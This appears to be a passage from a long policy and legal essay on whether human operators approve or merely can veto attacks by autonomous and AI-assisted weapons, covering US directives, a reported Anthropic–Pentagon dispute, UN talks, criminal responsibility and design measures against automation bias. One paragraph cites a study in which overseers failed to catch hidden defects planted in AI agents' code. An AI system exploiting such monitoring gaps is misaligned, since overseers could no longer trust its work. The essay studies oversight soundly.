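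The missile is Horowitz's best case. Soldiers have always fired weapons that they couldn't call back, and a rule requiring control until impact would ban ordinary artillery. The robotic aircraft is a harder case. Its commander has made the undisputed judgment that enemy bombers are lawful targets, but the software decides whether the object ahead is an enemy bomber. That may be fine over an empty ocean, but in the crowded Gulf, where the Vincennes shot down an airliner, identifying the aircraft was the decision that mattered most. Horowitz accepts part of this, since he thinks autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield and hardest to justify when software must judge whether a person is a combatant.

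Horowitz attributes the officials' mistake to the two meanings of "human in the loop". The phrase can mean that a person approves the particular attack, or only that a person ordered the mission. Colonel Pelini said in 2021 that the military lacked the authority to take the human out, which suggests the first meaning. If he was referring to the directive, he was wrong, though he may have meant his own unit's orders. Horowitz also recalls a senior Air Force official who promised "meaningful human control". The US government has consistently opposed that phrase because many of its existing guided weapons wouldn't meet the standard the phrase implies.

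He therefore wants officials to talk about human judgment and responsibility instead of the loop. Their statements would then be more accurate but less informative. Somebody orders nearly every military operation, so a promise of human judgment rules out very little. The phrase "in the loop" is confusing, but it at least gives journalists a reason to ask whether anybody looked at the target.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using them. This commitment requires human approval, both for the launch and for the information that reaches the president.

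### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon wanted full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* describes the company as reportedly willing to adapt its usage policies, but Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions. The one on fully autonomous weapons was stricter than the directive. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them.

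The dispute was about what the Pentagon might do later. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department isn't publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, in an autonomous weapon. Under the directive, officials could propose such a weapon and send it for review. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude in one, but didn't cover weapons using another company's software. It is also unclear whether the terms, which ruled out "fully" autonomous weapons, would have prohibited a weapon that gives its operator a few seconds to object. If not, a nominal veto might have satisfied them.

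There are reasonable arguments for and against letting a developer restrict how a military uses its model. The developer probably knows better than a general how often the model makes mistakes. But a military can't easily plan a campaign around software whose supplier may forbid a use that the government considers lawful. Voters also can't remove a company's chief executive, as they can a government.

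### The new doctrine and the June memorandum

The US military approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that it describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a summary of Western reporting by a Russian state news agency, adds that humans initiate the actions under the present rules. It also reports a suggestion that the speed of future wars, and rivals' success with AI, may require fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the changes resulted from years of study.

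If these accounts are right, the doctrine keeps people in charge of starting an attack for now and treats attacks started by machines as a future possibility. The word "monitoring" leaves open whether someone watching a machine attack could stop it or only report what it did. Sputnik's Chinese text instead has "under human control", which sounds stronger. The difference may just be due to translation, but in the rules for a real weapon it could determine whether the operator has a veto.

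Before the doctrine became public, President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline for the update and required a review every year after that. The memorandum aims to speed up AI adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also calls for AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and to respect the chain of command.

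The memorandum defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results "and take corrective action as needed". A veto would satisfy that definition, but apparently a software fix the week after a wrong attack would too, because the definition sets no deadline for the correction. The memorandum criticises America's competitors for neglecting human oversight, but it doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, which is the central standard of the directive it orders the Pentagon to revise.

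The memorandum is much more definite about companies. No supplier may have the ability to disable an AI system that US forces depend on, to prevent its use, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also orders agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year. It doesn't name Anthropic, but these clauses would prevent a dispute like Anthropic's from interrupting a military operation. They leave open whether a weapon's operator should have the power to stop it.

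The 90 days ended on 3 September. Three months later the Pentagon did not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remained the best public guide to its policy. Just Security had argued in July for updating the definitions without replacing them. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so outsiders may never see some of the new rules.

### Objections in Congress

The first objection came from Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth dated 12 June, which Senator Gallego's office (2026) published, he warned that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also made an argument that generals may find more persuasive. The United States fights from bases in other countries, and a host government might restrict the use of those bases or its airspace if an accident killed its citizens. An enemy could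 therefore try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers within two weeks. Among other things, he asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that risk, whether it had briefed allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and whether the group developing such weapons had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He was concerned that the revision might weaken testing and reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment, but he didn't ask for a rule that a person must approve or be able to veto every attack.

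One of his questions also covered targeting recommendations from AI-enabled decision-support systems, which are largely outside the scope of Directive 3000.09. The directive is the Pentagon's best-known rule about human judgment and machines, but it applies only to weapons. It therefore seems not to apply to Maven, the software that helped select targets in Iran and has probably influenced more American strikes than any other machine.

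A House draft of the 2027 defence bill would address that gap. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a clause that would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about using force. The clause covers planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending an attack. As the magazine quotes it, the clause doesn't itself require approval or a veto. Congress often changes or drops such clauses before a defence bill becomes law, so the June draft is better evidence of lawmakers' concerns than of what the Pentagon will have to do.

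The Pentagon is reorganising to use more of these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the planners want it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Creating it requires legislation, but according to their memo, if Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has.

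In October the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that the Pentagon's AI projects, including weapons, don't always follow the department's own guidelines closely. The projects it surveyed included software for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The guidelines were for AI in general, but Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to comply with the Pentagon's AI principles and strategy too.

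### Britain, Australia, China and Russia

American policy is unusually detailed, but other military powers have also avoided a firm rule that a person must approve each attack. In 2023 the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, which works with Human Rights Watch and favours a treaty on autonomous weapons, listed Britain, Australia, China and Russia among the countries that were investing in these weapons and had consistently resisted treaty negotiations.

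In 2022 Britain promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Like "appropriate levels of human judgment", this could mean approval for one weapon, a veto for another and a decision before launch for a third. Australia has said that designers, trainers, lawyers and commanders apply human control throughout a weapon's life. That is a sensible account of how militaries control weapons in general, but it doesn't require anybody to be able to stop a particular shot.

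The Chinese position is less strict than it sounds. In 2018 China supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it proposed to define them by five features, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. A gun with an off switch would therefore fall outside the ban, even if its operator never had time to use the switch. Of these four countries' positions, China's gives the most legal importance to the power to stop a weapon, but only as a reason to exempt the weapon from the ban.

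Russia argues that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. In an earlier paper for the UN talks, it also insisted that humanitarian concerns be balanced against states' defence interests. It is not asking for any new rule, including one that would require human approval or a veto.

Existing law contains a duty related to a veto. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which binds most countries but not the United States, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. It's unclear whether this only obliges people to use whatever power they have to stop an attack, or also obliges armies to build weapons that somebody can stop. On the first reading, an operator who recognises a school on her screen must cancel the attack if she can, but her army doesn't have to give her a way to do so.

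### The UN talks

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to review the treaty. Before the conference, Travers (2026) asked in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* whether it would be another missed opportunity. Russia stalled the talks at the start in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). On 18 November the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged governments to act and, in the full title of its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026), called on them to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

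The conference ended on 21 November, a day late, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus, so a few of its 128 member states can block a decision. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia raised procedural objections. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

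Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. If all 98 are members of the convention, they make up about three-quarters of it, but adopting a protocol requires consensus.

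Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes it less favourably, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The Swiss have a point, since the experts now have to produce a text. But the countries that blocked a treaty mandate in 2026 can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

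So the conference created no duty to have a human approve attacks or be able to veto them. It is also unclear what a future agreement would require, even if its supporters get the words "meaningful human control" into it. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow approval or an override in some cases, whereas Sharkey rejects both. Jurist cites UN guidance that describes autonomous weapons as weapons that identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. A government could therefore argue that a gun in veto mode isn't autonomous, because its operator has ten seconds to intervene.

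A rule that required approval for every attack would also prohibit the automatic gun modes that navies have relied on since 1980, and no country with such guns is likely to accept it. An exemption for defensive weapons that attack only equipment would be easier to negotiate, and Stop Killer Robots especially wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. In its directive, the Pentagon already uses a similar distinction to decide which weapons need senior review. But if the experts copy the directive's definition of equipment, the exemption would cover weapons that attack crewed aircraft like the two that Patriot missiles destroyed in 2003.

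## Who answers for an attack that nobody vetoed?

Suppose the imaginary battery beside the airfield is in veto mode. Its computer mistakes a small airliner for a missile and starts a ten-second countdown. The operator does nothing, the interceptor launches, and everyone on board the airliner dies.

A prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone of a war crime for an attack that nobody vetoed. The state may owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. The person who decided that the battery would fire unless somebody objected is often the most morally responsible, because that person had longer than the ten-second veto window to think about what could go wrong.

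### The operator

The laws of war count defensive fire as an attack, so the usual duties apply even though the crew was protecting a base. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise harm to civilians. These duties, like the duty to cancel an attack on a target that turns out not to be military, require only what is "feasible", meaning what is practically possible in the circumstances, and this operator had ten seconds.

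Breaking one of these duties isn't automatically a crime. Bo (2022), in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out that neither Additional Protocol I nor the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions. A prosecutor would have to show that the operator committed an unlawful attack by failing to stop it. But both treaties describe such crimes as acts, such as "launching" an attack. Protocol I does oblige states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act. The drafters of the Rome Statute deleted a provision on omissions, and scholars still disagree about whether the statute covers them.

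Even where people can be liable for failing to act, the operator must have been able to do what the law required. If her display showed no sign of an airliner, she probably could not have done it. Her liability also depends on why she did nothing.

| Why she did nothing | War crime under Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| She wanted the airliner destroyed | Yes | Yes, if omissions count |
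| She was virtually certain it was an airliner | Yes | Yes, if omissions count |
| She saw a real risk that it was, and let the countdown run | Probably | Probably not |
| She checked and believed it was a missile | No | No |
| She was busy with another track | No | No |

The treaties differ most over the operator who sees a risk and accepts it. Lawyers have read "wilfully" in Protocol I to include recklessness. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) reports that the International Criminal Court declined to relax this requirement in the Katanga case. The requirement matters for machine errors because few operators want to kill civilians, and one who doubts the computer usually only suspects a mistake.

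Prosecution is also awkward because nobody aimed at civilians. Neither treaty has a separate crime of failing to distinguish civilians from military targets. International courts have instead prosecuted indiscriminate attacks as attacks directed against civilians, a charge that fits poorly when the crew thought it was shooting at a missile.

The United States is a party to neither treaty. An American operator would normally answer under US military law, which can punish neglect of duty without proof that she meant any harm.

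### The commander

Command responsibility makes a commander criminally liable for crimes by forces under his effective control. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes, and that he failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or have them punished. The doctrine therefore applies only if somebody else committed a crime. In this case the operator probably didn't commit one, and Rethinking SLIC, a legal website, notes that the machine may not have either, because it has no guilty mind.

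The commander's own decision is a more promising basis for holding him responsible. In the ICRC's view, each strike by such a weapon is an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. Whoever orders veto mode must therefore judge in advance whether every strike that might follow, anywhere in the area while the mode is on, would be lawful. The battery's commander would need to find out which airliners pass and how reliably the computer tells them from missiles.

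The ICRC adds that advance instructions aren't enough, because the duty to cancel an unlawful attack continues. If a weapon acts too fast for anyone to intervene, the rules may require using one that allows intervention, where feasible. By that reasoning, a commander who could have defended the base in advisory mode may have broken the law by choosing veto mode. But governments disagree about how much the existing rules require, and such a breach wouldn't necessarily be a war crime.

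### The state and the developer

The state is the easiest party to hold responsible, because nobody has to prove that a particular soldier had a guilty mind. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explain that a state answers for what its agents do and fail to do. It may also be in breach if officials never properly reviewed the weapon's legality. But the law is unsettled on when an accident amounts to a breach, and in practice another state usually has to bring the claim. Iran brought one after the Vincennes shootdown, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without accepting legal liability.

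A state isn't normally responsible for a private developer's mistakes unless it directed or controlled the work or adopted the conduct as its own. An engineer who builds a weapon intending it to kill civilians could face prosecution, but writing a poor classifier doesn't show that intent. Victims' civil claims may also fail. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an American appeals court rejected a lawsuit that relatives of Flight 655 passengers brought against the government and the companies that had built Aegis. According to *Holding Killer Robots Accountable*, Singer and the writer August Cole thought new rules holding people accountable for a robot's lethal mistakes were more realistic than a ban.

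### Nobody to blame, or the wrong person?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons can leave no one who can fairly be held responsible. As Schieman summarises it, neither the engineers, the commander nor the machine could justly answer for a war crime committed by the machine. The more a weapon chooses for itself, the less its makers and users can predict what it will do, and punishing a machine achieves nothing. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons violates the ethics of war, which requires that somebody be responsible for an unjustified killing.

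A veto supplies an operator to answer for the attack, but if ten seconds was too short for her to reach a judgment, she is only formally responsible.

Sparrow's critics reply that there is always someone else who can answer for the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that someone must program the weapon and someone must decide to use it in a particular place. Gaeta, in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike*, argues that the act behind an unlawful attack is always the user's, even if the weapon hits something unintended. Unpredictability can then count against the commander instead of excusing him. The ICRC compares using a weapon whose effects the user can't foresee to "blind firing", and using such a weapon beside an air route is wrong even before it hits anything.

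This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is ever responsible, but it doesn't cover the case in which the engineers tested the software properly, the commander set sensible limits, and the computer still made a rare mistake. When a shell with a faulty fuse kills civilians, most people are willing to call it an accident. Whether Sparrow's gap is a reason to reject the weapon depends on whether a machine's choice of target is more like a faulty fuse or a soldier's decision.

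Müller argues in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News* that these weapons make it easier to hold people accountable for war crimes. Digital records can help, as the Vincennes tapes did, although even those tapes couldn't show why the petty officer made false reports.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that blame will fall on the wrong person, the nominal human controller, whom she calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the people inside, and in her account the operator protects the technology and the institutions behind it by absorbing the blame. In the airliner case, investigators would find that the operator had a cancel button and didn't press it, which is a simpler story than years of decisions about software and training. The recommended reprimand for the Patriot director in 2003 fits this pattern fairly well.

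But institutions don't always blame the operator. After the Tornado shootdown, US officials found that the crew had followed the rules. Elish's argument also shouldn't protect an operator who recognised the airliner and let the countdown run. Blame should depend on what the operator could have known and done, and legal theory can take that into account. In *Criminal Responsibility by Omission for Failures to Stop Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023), Bo argues that, at least in some situations, courts can't hold a person responsible for failing to stop a weapon unless that person could supervise it and intervene. She wants a treaty to require such control, partly so that someone remains accountable.

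A government could abuse that idea by adding a veto button mainly to have an operator to prosecute. Bo's proposal guards against this, at least on paper. According to the summary in the Asser Institute's *Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and international criminal law*, the treaty would have to ensure that operators can take the precautions it demands of them.

### Can a screen weaken responsibility?

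Cummings thinks an interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people from what they do. The operator sees a symbol instead of passengers, and may feel that the decision is partly the computer's.

Some of the evidence comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an authority figure told participants to give another person what they believed were electric shocks. Cummings reports that 70 per cent refused when they could see the victim, compared with 35 per cent when they could not. The higher figure seems to come from a version in which participants also had to force the victim's hand onto a plate, so it overstates the effect of seeing the victim by itself.

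The buffer explains strikes on people better than it explains the airliner case. An operator who believes she is shooting at a missile doesn't think anybody is on board, so a more vivid display of a missile wouldn't trouble her conscience. People also killed at a distance with artillery and bombs long before computers. Even where the buffer explains a failure, it doesn't excuse it, and the people who choose the display bear some responsibility.

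Cummings also cites evidence that accountability can improve performance. In a flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of automation bias. That is a reason not to excuse operators altogether, but it doesn't show that the threat of punishment would help an operator with ten seconds and no useful information. The threat might only make her afraid to cancel a correct launch.

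### Can limits set before launch be enough?

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the person controlling a weapon must fill three roles. That person must be a fail-safe who stops the weapon from hitting civilians when it goes wrong, an "accountability attractor" whom a court can fairly hold responsible, and a moral agent who makes the life-and-death decisions. The operator in the airliner case failed in the first role, may not be a fair person to prosecute, and never decided that anyone should die.

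Their scheme still allows a veto for defensive weapons aimed at equipment, such as this battery. But they also take the surroundings into account, and an air route with civilian traffic is a poor place for the exception. The scheme's main weakness is that one person may not be able to do all three jobs. A commander with a day to plan is better placed than the operator to answer for an attack, and is arguably a better moral agent, but he can't catch errors that happen when he isn't there.

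Wood (2026) argues that the decisive control can come entirely before launch. His article *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, published online in Ethics and Information Technology in November 2025, defends weapons that nobody can stop once they are running. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A competent user keeps it away from farms and building sites, or sends it at night when no one is working. If it destroys a bulldozer anyway, the user is responsible, because he knew of the risk and accepted it. Wood compares him to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

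Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending", because it carries out what its user has decided. He contrasts it with "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to hand over the decision. His main example is software that recommends targets. On his account, an officer who approves whatever the computer suggests may have less control than one who sets tight limits on a weapon and then can't call it back. This seriously challenges the assumption that approval always gives people more control than a veto, or than no veto at all.

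Under Wood's argument, the commander in the airliner case would be responsible whether or not an operator was watching. The argument is more convincing about responsibility than about control. Wood says a man who fires blindly into the air still controls his weapon and is using it criminally. If that counts as control, control does little to protect anyone. Wood also assumes that users act in good faith, understand the weapon, and don't use one that keeps learning in the field.

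The ICRC objects that circumstances change after the user sets the limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini likewise consider prior limits sufficient only if they restrict the area and time so tightly that each choice of target is clearly traceable to a person. Wood wants narrow limits too, so they might agree about a weapon that searches an empty stretch of desert for five minutes. They would probably disagree about a battery that stays on all day beside an airfield, where a diverted airliner can appear at any time.

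### Failing to veto and choosing veto mode

The operator's failure to act lasted ten seconds and left little evidence of what she was thinking. The decision to use veto mode is probably documented in an order, test results and a record of earlier false alarms. It was also an act, so no court would have to settle whether someone can be held responsible for an omission. *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", drawn up before a weapon is deployed, to establish who is responsible.

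It is harder to show that the choice of mode caused the deaths. In the earlier calculation, when the operator reviewed 80 per cent of cases, veto mode led to 30 wrong attacks per 1,000 recommendations. She had reviewed 20 of those and missed the error, so she would have approved them in advisory mode too. She never reviewed the other ten, which would not have been launched in advisory mode.

Requiring the operator's approval would therefore have prevented only a third of the wrong attacks, the ones for which she is least to blame. If she was busy with another track when the airliner appeared, the people aboard died because veto mode let the system fire without her approval. But if she studied the track and believed the computer, she would have approved the attack anyway, and investigators should look at the software, the display and her training instead of the mode.

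The commander may also have chosen correctly. In the same calculation, advisory mode would have missed 190 correct attacks, and missiles that got through could have killed many people on the base. A critic has to show that the choice was unreasonable given what the commander knew, for example because few missiles were coming and airliners passed every hour.

Convicting the commander of a war crime would not be much easier either. He may know that some wrong attacks are likely over a thousand recommendations without knowing that this airliner would be hit. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge, which would probably protect him as it protects an operator who takes a risk. It is easier to show that his choice breached the duty to take precautions, to discipline him for it, or to use it in a claim against his state.

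Sometimes the choice to use automatic mode isn't really the commander's. Army guidance had made automatic engagement the default for Patriot before the 2003 war, and the Pentagon's current rules let a Patriot battery run in veto mode without senior review. Bo and colleagues found that experts disagree about whether one commander must answer for the decision to use such a weapon or everyone in the chain of command shares that duty. If everyone shares it, each person can blame someone else. The state then has to answer for the arrangement, since it is responsible for setting up a chain of command in which people know which decisions are theirs.

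## What would make a veto effective?

To stop a wrong attack, an operator must decide in time, notice the error, be willing to refuse, and have a working control. The chances of these four multiply, so if each is 90 per cent, she stops only about 66 per cent of wrong attacks. Raising one of them to 100 per cent increases that to about 73 per cent.

Sharkey's minimum for meaningful control is awareness of the target area, the ability to notice changes since the attack was planned, active thought, enough time, and a quick way to abort. His list leaves out skill and the freedom to refuse without penalty, both of which the Patriot crews of 2003 needed. The Army had trained those crews to trust the system.

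### When nobody answers

The simplest protection against running out of time is to treat silence as a refusal. That turns veto mode into advisory mode. In the invented air-defence example, advisory mode prevented 19 correct attacks for each wrong one.

A battery can use different defaults for different objects. In that example, the operator failed to reach 200 recommendations, ten of them wrong. Suppose 150 of them were for objects falling like mortar shells, and the other 50, including nine of the ten errors, were for objects that might have been aircraft. If silence means "fire" for the shells and "do not fire" for the rest, total wrong attacks fall to 21, from 30 when silence always means "fire". The battery misses 41 correct attacks, compared with 190 when silence always means "do not fire". It therefore misses fewer than five correct attacks for each wrong one it prevents.

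### Choosing the mode by type of target

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) want governments to negotiate if-then rules of this kind. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part sets the minimum acceptable level of human control.

| Situation | Least human control |
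|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | A person picks the target, possibly from a program's list |
| Targets that planners chose in advance | A person approves, after confirming that nothing has changed |
| People, or vehicles with people inside, where there are no civilians, such as the high seas | A person approves |
| Defence against equipment only, in a predictable setting | A person supervises and can override |

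Amoroso and Tamburrini would normally move a weapon back towards the strictest level of control if it loiters, learns or works in a swarm. A proposal from the ICRC also varies control by target, but it permits some autonomy, within limits, unless a specific ban applies. Amoroso and Tamburrini would prohibit whatever governments haven't agreed to allow.

Militaries sometimes accept such limits without a treaty. An early version of Britain's Brimstone missile always searched for targets by itself. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

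Sorting by target can fail because the machine may misidentify the target. A rule that allowed a veto for missiles and required approval for aircraft would have put the British Tornado in the veto category, because the computer had classified it as a missile. It would be safer to allow veto mode only for objects moving in ways that no aircraft can. However, some missiles fly much like aircraft, and the battery would have to wait for approval to shoot at those.

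### Information that the machine didn't select

An operator with plenty of time may still see only what the software shows her. Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, argues that this differs from automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the "triage trap", the software has already filtered out the other targets. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, wants military doctrine to specify when software must show alternative targets, competing explanations or the uncertainty in its results.

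He describes an exercise in which a surveillance system lost track of a man who left a hotel by a side exit with his head lowered. The software gave that camera's feed a low priority. An analyst later rewound the footage and recognised the man by his uneven walk, which was possible only because the raw video was still available.

Talbert also proposes hiding the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded an initial judgment, so that the score doesn't anchor the analyst's own estimate. The analyst would see that the software recommends a building, but not the "94 per cent" score attached to it.

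The nearest experimental evidence concerns a stronger measure, hiding the recommendation itself. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people had to pick the ingredient in a meal that was highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click to see it. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose correctly 8 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the others. People with no AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time on the same questions, so hiding the suggestion at first undid only part of the harm. Talbert's milder measure might do less, and a crew with ten seconds to decide could not use a 30-second wait.

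Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people checking facts online made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, which supports Talbert's concern. But the best policy they identified was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and give people the uncertain ones, along with its predictions. That policy would be reckless in targeting unless the AI's confidence scores were reliable, and the experimental Air Force tool's scores were not.

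Another common proposal is to have the machine explain its recommendations. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of a study that gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when an attack might cause heavy collateral damage, and explanations reduced that distrust. Reducing distrust helps when the machine is right, but explanations that make people more willing to accept advice don't necessarily make them better at spotting bad advice. The explanations also come from the same machine that people are supposed to be checking.

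Telling operators to check more carefully may not be enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents that wrote software. The overseers ran tests and inspected the results, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on tasks where people tended to catch the defects and on tasks where they didn't.

Designers could therefore show the operator the information most likely to reveal a mistake. On the Vincennes, that was the aircraft's rate of climb. For the F/A-18, it was whether a second radar detected anything, and at Minab it was a recent photograph. Gathering this information beforehand takes staff time but adds only seconds to the decision.

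### A second person and a stated reason

Talbert's main structural proposal is that the person who finds a target with AI shouldn't also authorise the attack. The finder has already put effort into the target, and a second person can look at it afresh. American practice for targets that appear at short notice already works roughly this way. For units too small to separate the roles, Talbert suggests a short mental break or a second check. He accepts that separation takes more people and causes delay.

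Two people can still make the same mistake. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier studies, found automation bias in teams as well as individuals. At Minab, several reviewers relied on the same outdated record. A second person helps most if she has a different source of information.

Talbert would also require the person authorising an attack to state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria at this moment. If she can't, the attack pauses. He doesn't insist that the sentence be written down, but a written one would give investigators something to examine. A sentence such as "The database lists it as military" would have shown at once that nobody had looked at the school. The evidence for this measure is indirect. In a flight simulation, people who had to justify their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. Talbert warns that the exercise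 can become a ritual.

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion site, proposes similar ideas for a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's AI. A second officer would have to agree to strikes above a set level of risk. The legal officer would ask five questions, starting with whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. In the article's scenario the legal officer has 30 seconds, or six seconds for each question and its answer, which is feasible only if somebody has already gathered the evidence.

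### Training with wrong recommendations

Training is attractive for crews with short deadlines because it takes no time during an attack. One method is to let trainees experience the machine's mistakes instead of just warning them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this method in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 23 engineering students who ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it miss faults in training.

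The first time the aid missed a fault in the main test, 80 per cent of the students who had only received a warning also missed the fault, compared with 18 per cent of those who had already seen the aid fail. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, probably because the first group had by then seen the aid fail too.

The training did not reduce a different kind of error. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. A fifth of those who followed it had looked at all the data they needed to prove it wrong. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that found the opposite pattern. Wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them watch for missed alarms. An air-defence crew therefore needs practice with friendly aircraft that the computer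 has labelled as missiles, because practice with missiles that the computer failed to detect probably won't teach them to question a label.

Experience also helps people resist wrong advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. The review of earlier studies concluded that training can't prevent automation bias, which is compatible with the student experiment, where training reduced one kind of error but didn't eliminate it.

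Operators also lose skills they don't use. Kahn and colleagues report that the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 raised concern that automation had left pilots too little practice at flying by hand. Air-defence crews could regularly practise identifying tracks without the computer. Their training should also include plenty of correct recommendations from the computer, or they may learn to refuse good ones.

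### Freedom to refuse and a control that works

An operator who spots a possible error still has to decide whether to act on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which people look for uncertain signs of trouble and interpret them partly according to what a mistake or an intervention would cost. A simple version of the rule is to refuse when the chance that the machine is wrong exceeds

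*R ÷ (R + A)*

where *R* is the cost of refusing a correct attack and *A* is the cost of allowing a wrong one. If the costs are equal, the operator should refuse once an error is more likely than not. If her superiors punish mistaken refusals so heavily that *R* is four times *A* for her, she will wait until she is 80 per cent sure of an error. Few people can be that sure in ten seconds.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists among its conditions for real oversight that people know they may override the system and that doing so carries "no career cost". Talbert similarly argues that no interface will preserve judgment if commanders reward only speed. The Australian article ends by reminding officers, "You can say no", but that won't reassure anyone whose promotion depends on the number of strikes approved. Neither Talbert nor the Australian article supports its argument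 with a trial involving real crews. Complete immunity for refusals would be a mistake, because an operator who never had to answer for one could refuse whenever she felt unsure and leave the base undefended. Superiors could instead judge both refusals and approvals by whether the decision was reasonable given what the operator knew.

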